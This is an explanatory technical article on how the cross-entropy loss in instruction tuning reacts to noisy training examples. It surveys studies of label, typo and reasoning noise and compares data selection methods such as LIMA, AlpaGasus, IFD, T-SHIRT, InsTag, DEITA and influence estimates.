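# Data quality and the training loss in the instruction tuning of language models

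## What does instruction tuning train, and how does a bad example act on the model?

Instruction tuning turns a language model that continues text into one that follows requests. Developers take a model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on pairs of instructions and responses. People write some of these pairs, programs collect others from question-and-answer websites, and other language models generate many more. Some pairs are bad because the response states a falsehood, answers a different question or contains garbled text. Many researchers regard the choice of training examples as the main way to improve a model. Others attribute part of the problem to the training loss, the formula that training minimises, and argue that a different formula would make bad examples less harmful.

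A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often one token, while a word such as "jumps" may split into "jump" and "s" (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each possible next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

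Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, so that the token that came next in a web page or a book gets a high probability. The resulting base model can complete a sentence about almost anything, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given a question asking for France's capital, a base model might add the same question about Germany and then about Italy, since a question in a list is usually followed by another question. An instruction-tuned model replies "The capital of France is Paris."

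The usual way to get from one behaviour to the other is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses token by token. If the instruction is the question about France and the response is the sentence about Paris, the model has to predict "The" from the instruction alone, then "capital" from the instruction plus "The", and so on up to "Paris". At each step, the preceding response tokens come from the training example rather than the model's own output, so an error early in a response stays in the context for every later prediction.

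Developers normally leave the instruction's own tokens out of the loss, a practice called prompt masking, so the model learns from the responses, as Lambert stresses. Otherwise, SFT is pretraining continued on different data. It uses the same loss but smaller batches, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is typically ten to a hundred times lower. Further stages often follow, such as training on people's preferences between responses.

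### The loss and its gradient

Write $x$ for the instruction and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the tokens of the response. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. Such products are extremely small, so it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The standard SFT loss, in the form that Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, sets out, is minus that sum:

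$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, also called the negative log-likelihood. The target token $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the training response. A target token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Training changes the model by way of the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each number inside the model changes. Just before the probabilities, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts scores into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a target token $y$, the loss at one position is therefore $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating gives

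$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for every other token } k.$$

Training moves the scores against the gradient. The target token's score gets an upward push of size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) explains that every other token's score gets a downward push equal to that token's own probability. The other tokens' probabilities add up to $1 - p$, so the total downward push equals the upward push.

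A target token at $p = 0.9$ thus gets a push of 0.1, and one at $p = 0.01$ gets a push of 0.99, about ten times as large. The push can never exceed 1, even though the loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a token at $p = 0.0001$ gets hardly more of a push than one at $p = 0.01$.

Suppose the training set also contains the response "The capital of France is Lyon." Everything up to the last word is harmless. At the last word, suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.09 over the rest of the vocabulary. (These figures are invented, and each city's name counts as one token.) Training then pushes the scores as follows:

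| Token | Probability | Push if the response has "Paris" | Push if the response has "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Lyon | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.99 |
| All others together | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The faulty response raises the score of the wrong answer, and nearly all of its downward push falls on the right answer, because that answer had nearly all of the probability. If the model sees the faulty pair again when the probability of "Lyon" has risen to 0.5, the upward push on the score of "Lyon" is still 0.5. It disappears only when the model is certain of "Lyon". Correct pairs push the other way. If one in ten otherwise identical responses says "Lyon", the average push on its score reaches zero when the model gives it a probability of 0.1. With enough training, cross-entropy therefore leads the model to reproduce the frequencies in the training data, including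 the frequency of errors.

A push on one score also changes other scores, because training can only alter the parameters, and the same parameters produce the scores at every position of every response. An adjustment that makes "Lyon" more likely here may shift predictions about very different questions. This is one reason researchers worry about large pushes from a few bad tokens.

### Why an unlikely token is ambiguous

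The good pair also contains an unlikely token. A base model that tends to follow one question with another will give a low probability to "The" as the first token of the reply. If that probability is 0.01, the same as for "Lyon", the push is again 0.99. This push is the most useful one in the example because it teaches the model to answer the question instead of adding another. The two pushes are the same size because the size depends only on $p$, and cross-entropy has no term for whether the target is right.

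Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, call low probabilities "inherently ambiguous" during fine-tuning. A low-probability token may mark a gap in the model's knowledge that training could fill, or it may conflict with something the model already has right. They credit cross-entropy with what they call coverage, meaning that it trains the model most strongly on whatever it has not yet learned, so new facts and unfamiliar steps of reasoning do not get lost. The same property also makes it train the model most strongly on mistakes in the data.

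A third kind of unlikely token is one of several valid wordings, rather than a mistake or a lesson. The response could just as correctly have read "It's Paris" or "Paris is the capital of France". *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) draws attention to positions that allow many valid continuations, where each has a modest probability because the alternatives share the rest. Training hard on such a token mostly teaches the model one writer's phrasing. A long response mixes essential reasoning, interchangeable wording, formatting habits and the occasional error.

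The rest of the model's prediction may help to tell the cases apart. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two typical situations. In one, the model is uncertain, with its probability spread over many tokens, and the target may supply useful information. In the other, the model puts most of its probability on a single sensible alternative, and the target may be noise, meaning that it teaches the wrong thing. The "Lyon" example fits the second situation well.

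A correct token can also contradict a confident prediction. This happens with "The" as the first token of an answer if the base model puts most of its probability on "What", the start of another question. The same can happen with facts. Burundi made Gitega its political capital in 2019, in place of Bujumbura. A base model trained mostly on older text may give "Bujumbura" 0.90 and "Gitega" 0.01, the same figures as for Paris and Lyon, but here the unlikely token is the true one. The spread of the probabilities is a clue, perhaps a good one on average, but it can't show whether a particular token is correct. That takes information from another source, such as an atlas, a person who knows the subject or a better model.

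### Better examples or a different loss

One position is to apply that information to the data. If the person or program assembling the training set removes the Lyon pair, the model never trains on it, and the larger updates that cross-entropy produces for unfamiliar text become an advantage. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known statement of this position, proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, according to which a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough, and people can check a small set closely. Zhou, Liu and colleagues assembled exactly 1,000 examples, taking most from online forums and how-to articles and writing most of the rest themselves.

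The case for curated data, meaning examples that people or programs have written, checked or chosen for quality, does not depend on that hypothesis. Lambert rejects the hypothesis because a few thousand examples can change a model's manner without doing as much for harder abilities, but still lists high-quality data as key to performance. Shi finds that researchers who favour very large datasets and researchers who favour small ones both want the examples to be good and varied. Curation takes labour. Automatic data selection, which scores a large pool of examples and keeps a subset, reduces that labour, but the quality of the subset depends on the score.

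The other position starts from the loss. Fan, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that cross-entropy depends so heavily on high-quality pairs because it treats all examples alike, and that checking the widely used datasets takes more human effort than developers can easily provide. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, point out that the classical results in favour of cross-entropy concern models that learn from scratch. At the start of such training, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token a probability of around 0.00003, so a low probability is no reason to doubt the target. But a base model's predictions already reflect a great deal of knowledge, its prior, so a target that it finds very unlikely is at least somewhat suspect. Li, Qiu and colleagues also doubt that a model should have to reproduce every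 token of a response verbatim, since responses may run to thousands of tokens.

Changing the loss usually means attaching a token weight $w_t$, a number that scales how much each target token contributes:

$$L_w = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Standard SFT sets every weight to 1. If the weight is instead the probability $p$ that the model currently gives the target, treated as a constant when computing the gradient, the push changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$ it falls only from 0.1 to 0.09, but at $p = 0.01$ it falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. This is a simple prior-leaning loss, which gives little weight to target tokens that have low probability under the model. It nearly eliminates the push toward "Lyon", but also the pushes toward "The" and "Gitega".

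Li, He and colleagues observe that filtering fits the same formula, with weights restricted to 0 and 1. The practical difference is mostly in what sets the weight. A curator can use evidence from outside the model, but often has to keep or discard a whole response, and decides before training begins. A loss can weight each token separately and adjust as the model changes, but in its simplest form it uses only the model's own probabilities. Fan and colleagues present their loss as a complement to filtering. How far a loss could replace filtering depends on how often the unlikely tokens in a dataset are mistakes rather than what the model should learn, which varies with both the data and the base model.

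### What the main benchmarks measure

Both camps support their claims with scores on a few public tests. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and reports how often a language-model judge prefers its responses to those of a fixed baseline model. Such judges tend to favour long responses, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a version that estimates what the result would be if both models' responses were equally long. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which tests a model on 80 questions with follow-ups, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. The judge is again usually a strong language model.

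The company Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard from 2023 and has since archived it. The leaderboard measured knowledge, reasoning and mathematics with academic tests that have known answers, so it needed no judge. Its original six tests included MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the six tests with six others, so averages from the two versions are not comparable.

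## Which kinds of noise do harm, and how much?

Noise in the instruction affects training differently from noise in the response. Prompt masking excludes the instruction from the loss, so a misspelt word there can only change the context from which the model predicts the response. A wrong word in the response is itself a target, so the loss directly pushes the model to raise its probability.

Errors also differ in how consistent they are with one another. Suppose a hundred responses in a training set give the wrong capital of France. If each names a different city, only one example trains the model toward any particular wrong answer, but if they all name Lyon, a hundred examples train it toward Lyon. Random errors come from careless slips, or from software that pairs responses with the wrong instructions. Consistent errors come from misconceptions that many writers share, or from a language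 model that makes the same mistake whenever it generates answers on some subject. Examples that someone plants to make a model harmful are usually consistent too.

### Wrong answers and typing errors

Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, compared noise in the two places. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, which range from 124 million to seven billion parameters, on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples and tested the models on clean examples.

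Label flips changed only the response. They swapped "positive" and "negative", replaced an answer with the answer to a different question, or replaced a translation with an unrelated French sentence. Typing errors changed one character in about a tenth of the input's words, and grammatical errors such as "the food were terrible" affected about 15% of the words. The scores below measure accuracy for sentiment, and overlap with the correct text for question answering and translation.

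| Task | Model | Clean data | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips | 40% typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
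| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Qwen2 shows the sharpest contrast between flipped labels and typing errors. Flipping 40% of the labels lowers its sentiment accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy is still 94.2% when 40% of the reviews contain typing errors, and grammatical errors did about as little harm. But these amounts of noise are far from equal, because a flipped label replaces the entire response, while typing errors at the 40% level leave about 96% of the input's words intact.

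Some scores do not fall steadily as the noise increases. Llama-2's score on questions drops to 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but reaches 73.9 with 40%. On sentiment, it does better with 30% flipped labels than with clean data. These reversals are probably due to chance, since it is hard to see how extra wrong answers could help. Li and Sen repeated the Llama-2 sentiment run at 40% flipped labels with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Accuracy was 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2, whereas the same seeds gave between 94.0 and 94.5 with clean data.

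Heavy response noise made the outcome worse on average and much less predictable. Li and Sen repeated only the sentiment runs, so the 52.2 on questions may be one unlucky run. GPT-2's jump to 44.0 with typing errors may also be due to chance, since it did not appear at 20 or 30%. In experiments with this much noise, two single runs can differ by ten points by chance.

The harm also depends on which examples are wrong. With 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 82.3 when the flipped reviews were chosen at random and 75.5 when they were chosen for their influence on the model. The GPT-2 figure in the table matches the second result, so it probably overstates the harm from random flips.

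### Scrambled instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, added much more noise to instructions. They combined about 123,000 pairs from three public datasets and damaged 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the instructions. Their six methods were to remove function words such as "the" and "of", or to shuffle, delete, replace, insert or misspell words, mostly at a rate of one word in four. They did not change the responses or any accompanying text, such as a paragraph to summarise. They then trained Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion, for one pass through the data.

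The damage made little difference on MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, a collection of 23 hard reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1 70B scored 78.6 on MMLU, 82.0 on GSM8K and 81.7 on BBH with every instruction damaged, compared with 78.1, 82.3 and 81.8 with none damaged. The 8B model gained three points on BBH with all instructions damaged but lost slightly with 50% or 75% damaged, which again looks like variation between runs.

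Alajrami and colleagues also shuffled all the words of every instruction in one of the datasets. The 8B model scored 62.3 on BBH and 58.0 on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 with the original instructions. The researchers suggest that noisy instructions keep a model from relying on exact phrasing. But the gains are about as large as the spread between repeated runs, so it is safer to conclude only that shuffling did no harm.

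These benchmarks are a lenient test of instruction following. The prompts contained worked examples, and base models did almost as well without instruction tuning. Qwen-2.5 7B, for example, scored 74.3 on MMLU both before and after instruction tuning. A model trained on scrambled instructions might still be worse at obeying a word limit or a request to leave something out. If the scrambling changes what an instruction asks for, the original response is in effect a wrong one.

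### Random and consistent errors

Cross-entropy leads a model toward the frequencies in its training data, which helps to explain why flips did much more harm in sentiment than in translation. A review has only one wrong label, so with 40% flips the data favour the right label by just 60 to 40, and a small disturbance can reverse the model's choice. Unrelated French sentences have little in common, so no single wrong translation becomes nearly as likely as the right one, and Llama-2 lost less than two points in translation. Qwen2 lost 18 points in question answering, although the replacement answers were random too, possibly because nearly all of them shared the fault of not coming from the passage.

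Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, isolated the effect of consistency by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability and all the wrong ones together 41%. When the wrong solutions followed one false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, which is no preference. Smaller models had no preference even when the errors were random. But random errors divide their share of the probability among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can still be the most probable one.

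Real mistakes are more consistent than those that experimenters usually inject. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) trained a model to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Experts' mistakes, affecting 5.5% of the labels, lowered its score from 94.0 to 89.8. Simulated mistakes at a similar rate lowered it only to 93.7, even though the simulation copied how often annotators mistook each category for each of the others. People tend to err on ambiguous words, such as "Swiss" taken for a place, while the simulation chose words at random. Mistakes in a language model's labels also did more harm than simulated ones (a score of 62.6 against 68.6), though for one rule-based source of labels the simulated mistakes did more harm.

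### Clean patterns first, errors later

Networks tend to learn the correct pattern before they memorise exceptions to it. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens even in simple linear models. Early in training, correct examples push the parameters in similar directions and their effects add up, while random errors push in many directions and largely cancel. Once the model gives the correct targets high probabilities, correct examples change the parameters less, and the wrong targets, which are still improbable, dominate the later updates.

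In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add four-digit numbers, using data in which 5% of the sums were wrong. They scored the first digit of each answer. After about 4,000 training steps, the models got this digit right for nearly all of the corrupted examples, although they had seen those examples only with wrong sums. After step 5,000 they began to reproduce the wrong sums, and they eventually memorised them. They still answered new problems almost perfectly, so a model can memorise a few random errors without losing the ability to generalise.

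Pretraining lengthens the period before a model starts to memorise wrong labels. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an earlier model that labels text instead of generating it, on data with up to half of the labels scrambled. Performance on new text rose quickly, stayed level for several epochs (passes through the training set), and then fell as BERT memorised the errors. Noise of 30% lowered performance by only 0.9% when training stopped during the level period. More noise made that period shorter, and a BERT without pretraining had no level period.

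The number of epochs matters most for random errors. In one epoch, a model meets each isolated error once and has little chance to memorise it, but each further epoch repeats it. Consistent errors reinforce one another from the start, so stopping early protects less against them. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that their model memorised real labelling mistakes immediately and simulated ones only later. Li and Sen trained on sentiment and question data for only two or three epochs, and flipped labels still did great damage.

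Stopping early also has a drawback, because a model that does not learn isolated errors may also fail to learn from a single correct example, such as one that names Gitega as Burundi's political capital. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT needed at least 25 examples of a rare category to predict that category at all, and about 100 to predict it well.

### From labels to full responses

Unlike a wrong sentiment label, a false explanation of two hundred words may still contain something correct to learn from, such as good grammar, relevant facts and sound steps. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, used ChatGPT to write both a true and a false explanation for about 20,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice. As the share of false responses rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 25, the average benchmark score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 fell from 57.0 to 55.8, 54.1, 51.1 and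 45.7. More epochs steadily lowered the scores only when every response was false.

On MMLU, the same model scored 49.3 when 75% of its training responses were false and 19.7 when all of them were. Guessing gives 25, and a model can score reliably below that only by using information about which answer is right. When every response was false, the model learned a consistent rule of picking a wrong option. The correct responses in the 75% mixture were enough to prevent most of this.

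In experiments on worked solutions, the harm depended heavily on the form of the error. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on a larger model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 23% after training on solutions with correct final answers and 19% after training on those with wrong ones, compared with 17% for correct solutions written by people. They suggest that the wrong solutions did better than the human ones because model-written text is closer to what the model already predicts, and because many of the wrong solutions contained only a minor slip. Accuracy fell from 23% to 18% when solutions full of invented formulas made up a quarter of the data, and to 8% when they made up all of it.

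Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found a similar tolerance in a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 4,618 long solutions. Training on correct solutions raised its average score from 56.7 to 66.3. The score still reached 63.1 when the solutions ended in wrong answers, and 62.0 when 70% of the digits were replaced with random ones. With all digits random, it fell to 2.7. Shuffling all the reasoning steps left the score at 56.1, no better than before training, and inserting stray steps throughout lowered it to 44.5.

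Smaller models seem to tolerate less noise. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on solutions containing six kinds of arithmetic and reasoning error that the model had made, with each error carried through to the end of the solution. As the corrupted share of the training data rose from zero to 100%, the model's success rate on GSM8K, with two attempts allowed, fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last. Correct working followed by a wrong final answer did the most harm, even more than solutions that were wrong throughout, because it teaches the model to write an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning, and the test checks only the answer.

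The percentages from classification therefore do not transfer to open-ended responses. A training set with 40% wrong labels is close to useless for some models, while one with 40% flawed explanations may lower scores by only a few points. The greater harm from consistent errors seems to apply to open-ended responses too, as Cho's results at 100% suggest. All these experiments use tasks with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about responses that are evasive, padded or badly organised.

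A remedy needs to address wrong responses, especially mistakes that recur in the same form and answers that contradict the reasoning given for them. It can mostly ignore clumsy instructions. Recurring mistakes are particularly hard to handle with a loss that relies on the model's own probabilities, because each repetition makes the mistake more probable, until it no longer stands out as an error. Random wrong answers stay improbable for longer, so a loss that handles them in an experiment may still fail on the errors of real annotators or of a language model that writes training data.

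## How do data selection methods work, and what did they show?

Until 2023, most researchers tried to improve instruction tuning by collecting more examples, in some cases millions. LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,000 chosen examples, did much to change that. They built it to test the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that tuning mainly teaches style and format. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 examples themselves.

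A Stack Exchange answer qualified only if it was the top answer to its question, had a score of at least 10 and was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. A program also removed answers written in the first person. These rules select for popularity, length and tone, and they favour correct answers only to the extent that forum users vote for them.

LIMA's base model was LLaMA with 65 billion parameters. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's response at least as good as that of GPT-4, then the strongest model, in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 prompts with responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. But the two training sets differ in source and style as well as size, so this comparison can't show whether quality matters more than quantity.

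Smaller experiments better separated the effects of quality, variety and quantity. Zhou and colleagues trained a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters on different sets of 2,000 examples, and ChatGPT graded its responses from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the average grade by half a point. The varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than wikiHow articles, whose instructions are all how-to questions. Making the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16 times larger did not improve the grades, although adding new kinds of examples might have.

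Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews evidence that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but concludes that reasoning ability may not be so superficial. Zhou and colleagues themselves noted that people can't choose and write examples this carefully on a large scale. Other researchers soon looked for ways to score examples automatically.

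### Grading by a stronger model

The most direct method is to have a stronger model rate the data. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca responses from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 pairs that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on them. On 730 instructions from four test sets, GPT-4 judged both models better than those trained on all of Alpaca or on 9,229 random pairs. Three people also compared the larger model with its full-data counterpart on 160 prompts. The model trained on the selected pairs won 63, tied 64 and lost 33.

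Another experiment casts doubt on whether the filter worked by removing wrong answers. A threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000 pairs, and a model trained on these did better than the full-data model on two test sets but not on the other two. Removing the 13,000 responses with the lowest accuracy ratings therefore changed fairly little. Most of the improvement came from removing another 30,000 that ChatGPT had rated 4 out of 5. The rating probably also reflects how full or polished a response is.

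### Difficulty

ChatGPT's rating takes no account of what the model in training can already do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, used that model's own loss instead. A high loss alone is a poor guide, because some text is hard to predict whatever the instruction. Their score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), therefore compares the loss with and without the instruction:

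$$\text{IFD} = \frac{L(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction})}{L(\text{response})}$$

Both losses are per-token averages. A low ratio means the instruction makes the response easy to predict, so the model has little to learn about following it. A ratio above 1 means the instruction makes the response harder to predict, which suggests that the response does not match the instruction.

Li and colleagues first group similar instructions into 100 clusters and train the base model briefly on ten examples from each, to give it some exposure to instructions. They then use this model to compute the IFD of every example. Finally, they discard the examples that score above 1 and train a fresh copy of the base model on those with the highest remaining scores.

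The following figures are invented. The last column gives perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. Later papers usually define IFD as a ratio of perplexities.

| Response | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence with its spelling corrected | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| The opening of a famous poem | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
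| A short story on a given theme | 2.50 | 2.20 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| An answer to a different question | 2.00 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

The instruction for the spelling task already contains nearly every word of the response, so the ratio is low. A story with a given theme could still go many ways, so the ratio is high. The two definitions can also rank examples differently. The story ranks above the poem by the ratio of losses but below it by the ratio of perplexities, which depends only on the difference between the losses.

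LLaMA 7B trained on the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD, about 2,600 pairs, beat the model trained on the full set when GPT-4 judged their responses to about 1,000 instructions. Three people compared the responses to 100 of those instructions, and the model trained on the 5% had 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses. Training on the examples with the lowest IFD produced the worst models. Training on those with the highest undivided loss (the loss on the response given the instruction) also gave worse results than training on the full set.

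The second dataset was WizardLM, 70,000 pairs with instructions that a program had made harder with ChatGPT's help. The model trained on the top 10% also won when GPT-4 judged, but human judges were nearly evenly divided, with 37 wins and 31 losses. The average score on four academic tests fell from 52.8 to 51.6.

IFD doesn't measure correctness, and it can score a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose that in the response "The capital of France is Lyon", the five tokens before the city have a total loss of 10 without the instruction and 2 with it. "Paris" would add about 0.1 to both totals, for a ratio of 2.1/10.1, or 0.21. "Lyon" adds 4.6 to both, because the start of the sentence already makes it unlikely, and the ratio rises to 0.45. The wrong answer is therefore more likely to be selected for training. If the score is computed from perplexities instead of losses, the two answers get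 the same score.

Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, address two other weaknesses. The first is that IFD averages over all tokens, including many that have nothing to do with the instruction. Once a response contains "famous scientist" and then "Albert", the model expects "Einstein" whatever the question was. For each token they compute

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

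where $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier response tokens. The perplexity version of IFD is $e$ raised to minus the average of $\Delta_t$. If $\Delta_t$ were 0.01 at every token, the score would be 0.99, close to the best possible, although the instruction would hardly matter anywhere. In a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, about 22% of the tokens have a $\Delta_t$ no further than 0.01 from zero when GPT-2 computes it. T-SHIRT averages only over the half or three quarters of tokens with the largest $\Delta_t$, positive or negative.

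The other weakness is that the score is unstable. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, it fell sharply when they replaced "average" with "mean" in the instruction. T-SHIRT therefore scores 30 copies of each example, making small random changes in each copy to the numbers that represent its tokens. It first picks the examples with the highest average scores, twice as many as it needs, and then keeps the half whose scores vary least.

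They selected 5% of the 52,000 GPT-4 pairs this way and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on them. The average over eight benchmarks, two of which use a language model as judge, was about five points higher than with training on the full set. The selection took 40 minutes on one GPU.

### Tags, learned scores and coverage

Scoring each example separately does not measure how the examples work together. If a thousand near-copies of one good example all score highly, a ranking puts all of them in the training set. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses tags to prevent this. ChatGPT labels each instruction with the intentions it finds, such as "information request" or "mathematics". A program then discards rare tags and merges those that mean the same, which reduced more than 100,000 tags to about 6,600. The method measures an instruction's complexity by its number of tags and a dataset's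 diversity by the share of all tags it covers.

The selection program sorts the instructions by number of tags and goes down the list, taking each one that adds a tag not yet covered. At the end of the list, it clears its record of covered tags and repeats the process with the remaining instructions until it has selected enough. Lu and colleagues chose 6,000 examples this way from 306,044 in four public datasets. The chosen examples had 16.6 tags each on average, compared with 4.5 in the whole pool.

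A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on these scored 6.44 out of 10 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge. Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 125,000 conversations, scored 6.39. The first score is an average over three rounds of judging with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the two models are about equal. A comparison of ten subsets of 6,000 examples gives stronger evidence. All ten had full tag coverage, and they ranged from 6.7 to 16.6 tags per instruction. Each beat a random subset, and scores tended to rise with the number of tags. Since the tags describe only the instruction, the method can't distinguish a response full of errors from a perfect one.

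DEITA, a method by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, selects examples by complexity, quality and diversity. As Fu and colleagues describe it, ChatGPT first grades a sample of examples for complexity and quality, and two smaller models trained on those grades then score a large pool more cheaply. A typical diversity filter goes down the ranked list and skips any example too similar to one it has already taken, judging similarity by comparing lists of numbers that represent the examples' meaning. When Fu and colleagues trained models on the 5% of the GPT-4 pairs that DEITA selected, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 45.6, compared with 42.2 for the full set, and Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 56.0, compared with 52.5.

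*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines DEITA's quality scores with a new measure of coverage. To measure coverage, it uses features from a sparse autoencoder in place of tags from a language model. This network learns to describe each conversation by a few active features out of 16,384, which are ordered from broad to specific. The method keeps at most 64 per conversation. A specific feature also counts towards the broader ones that usually occur with it.

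H-MSAE builds the subset one example at a time. An example gains value from its quality score and from each feature it covers, but a feature adds less value as more of the selected examples share it. H-MSAE took about seven hours to select 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3, a public training set, while MIG, a tag-based method, took more than 36. Qwen3 models of three sizes had a higher overall average score when trained on H-MSAE's selection than when trained on the full set or on 50,000 examples chosen in any of eight other ways.

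### Influence on other examples

A further group of methods estimates what training on an example would do to the rest of the model's behaviour. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on a candidate example $z$, and $g_v$ the gradient on an example $v$ of the task that the model should learn. One small training step on $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_z$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss on $v$ then changes by approximately

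$$-\eta \, g_v \cdot g_z.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on $z$ lowers the loss on $v$. LESS, a method by Xia, Malladi and colleagues, uses this kind of estimate to select training data for a target task. Fu and colleagues object that such methods need a lot of computation and a separate set of target examples.

The target examples also supply outside information about what is correct. If one of them gives Paris as the capital of France, then with the probabilities in the earlier example, it pushes the score of "Paris" up by 0.10 and that of "Lyon" down by 0.01. The faulty pair pushes them by −0.90 and +0.99. Multiplying the two pushes for each word and adding the results gives about −0.1, so the faulty pair counts as harmful. IFD, which lacks this information, favors it. But influence can only detect errors that affect the target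 examples, so it may miss a false statement about chemistry if the targets are about geography.

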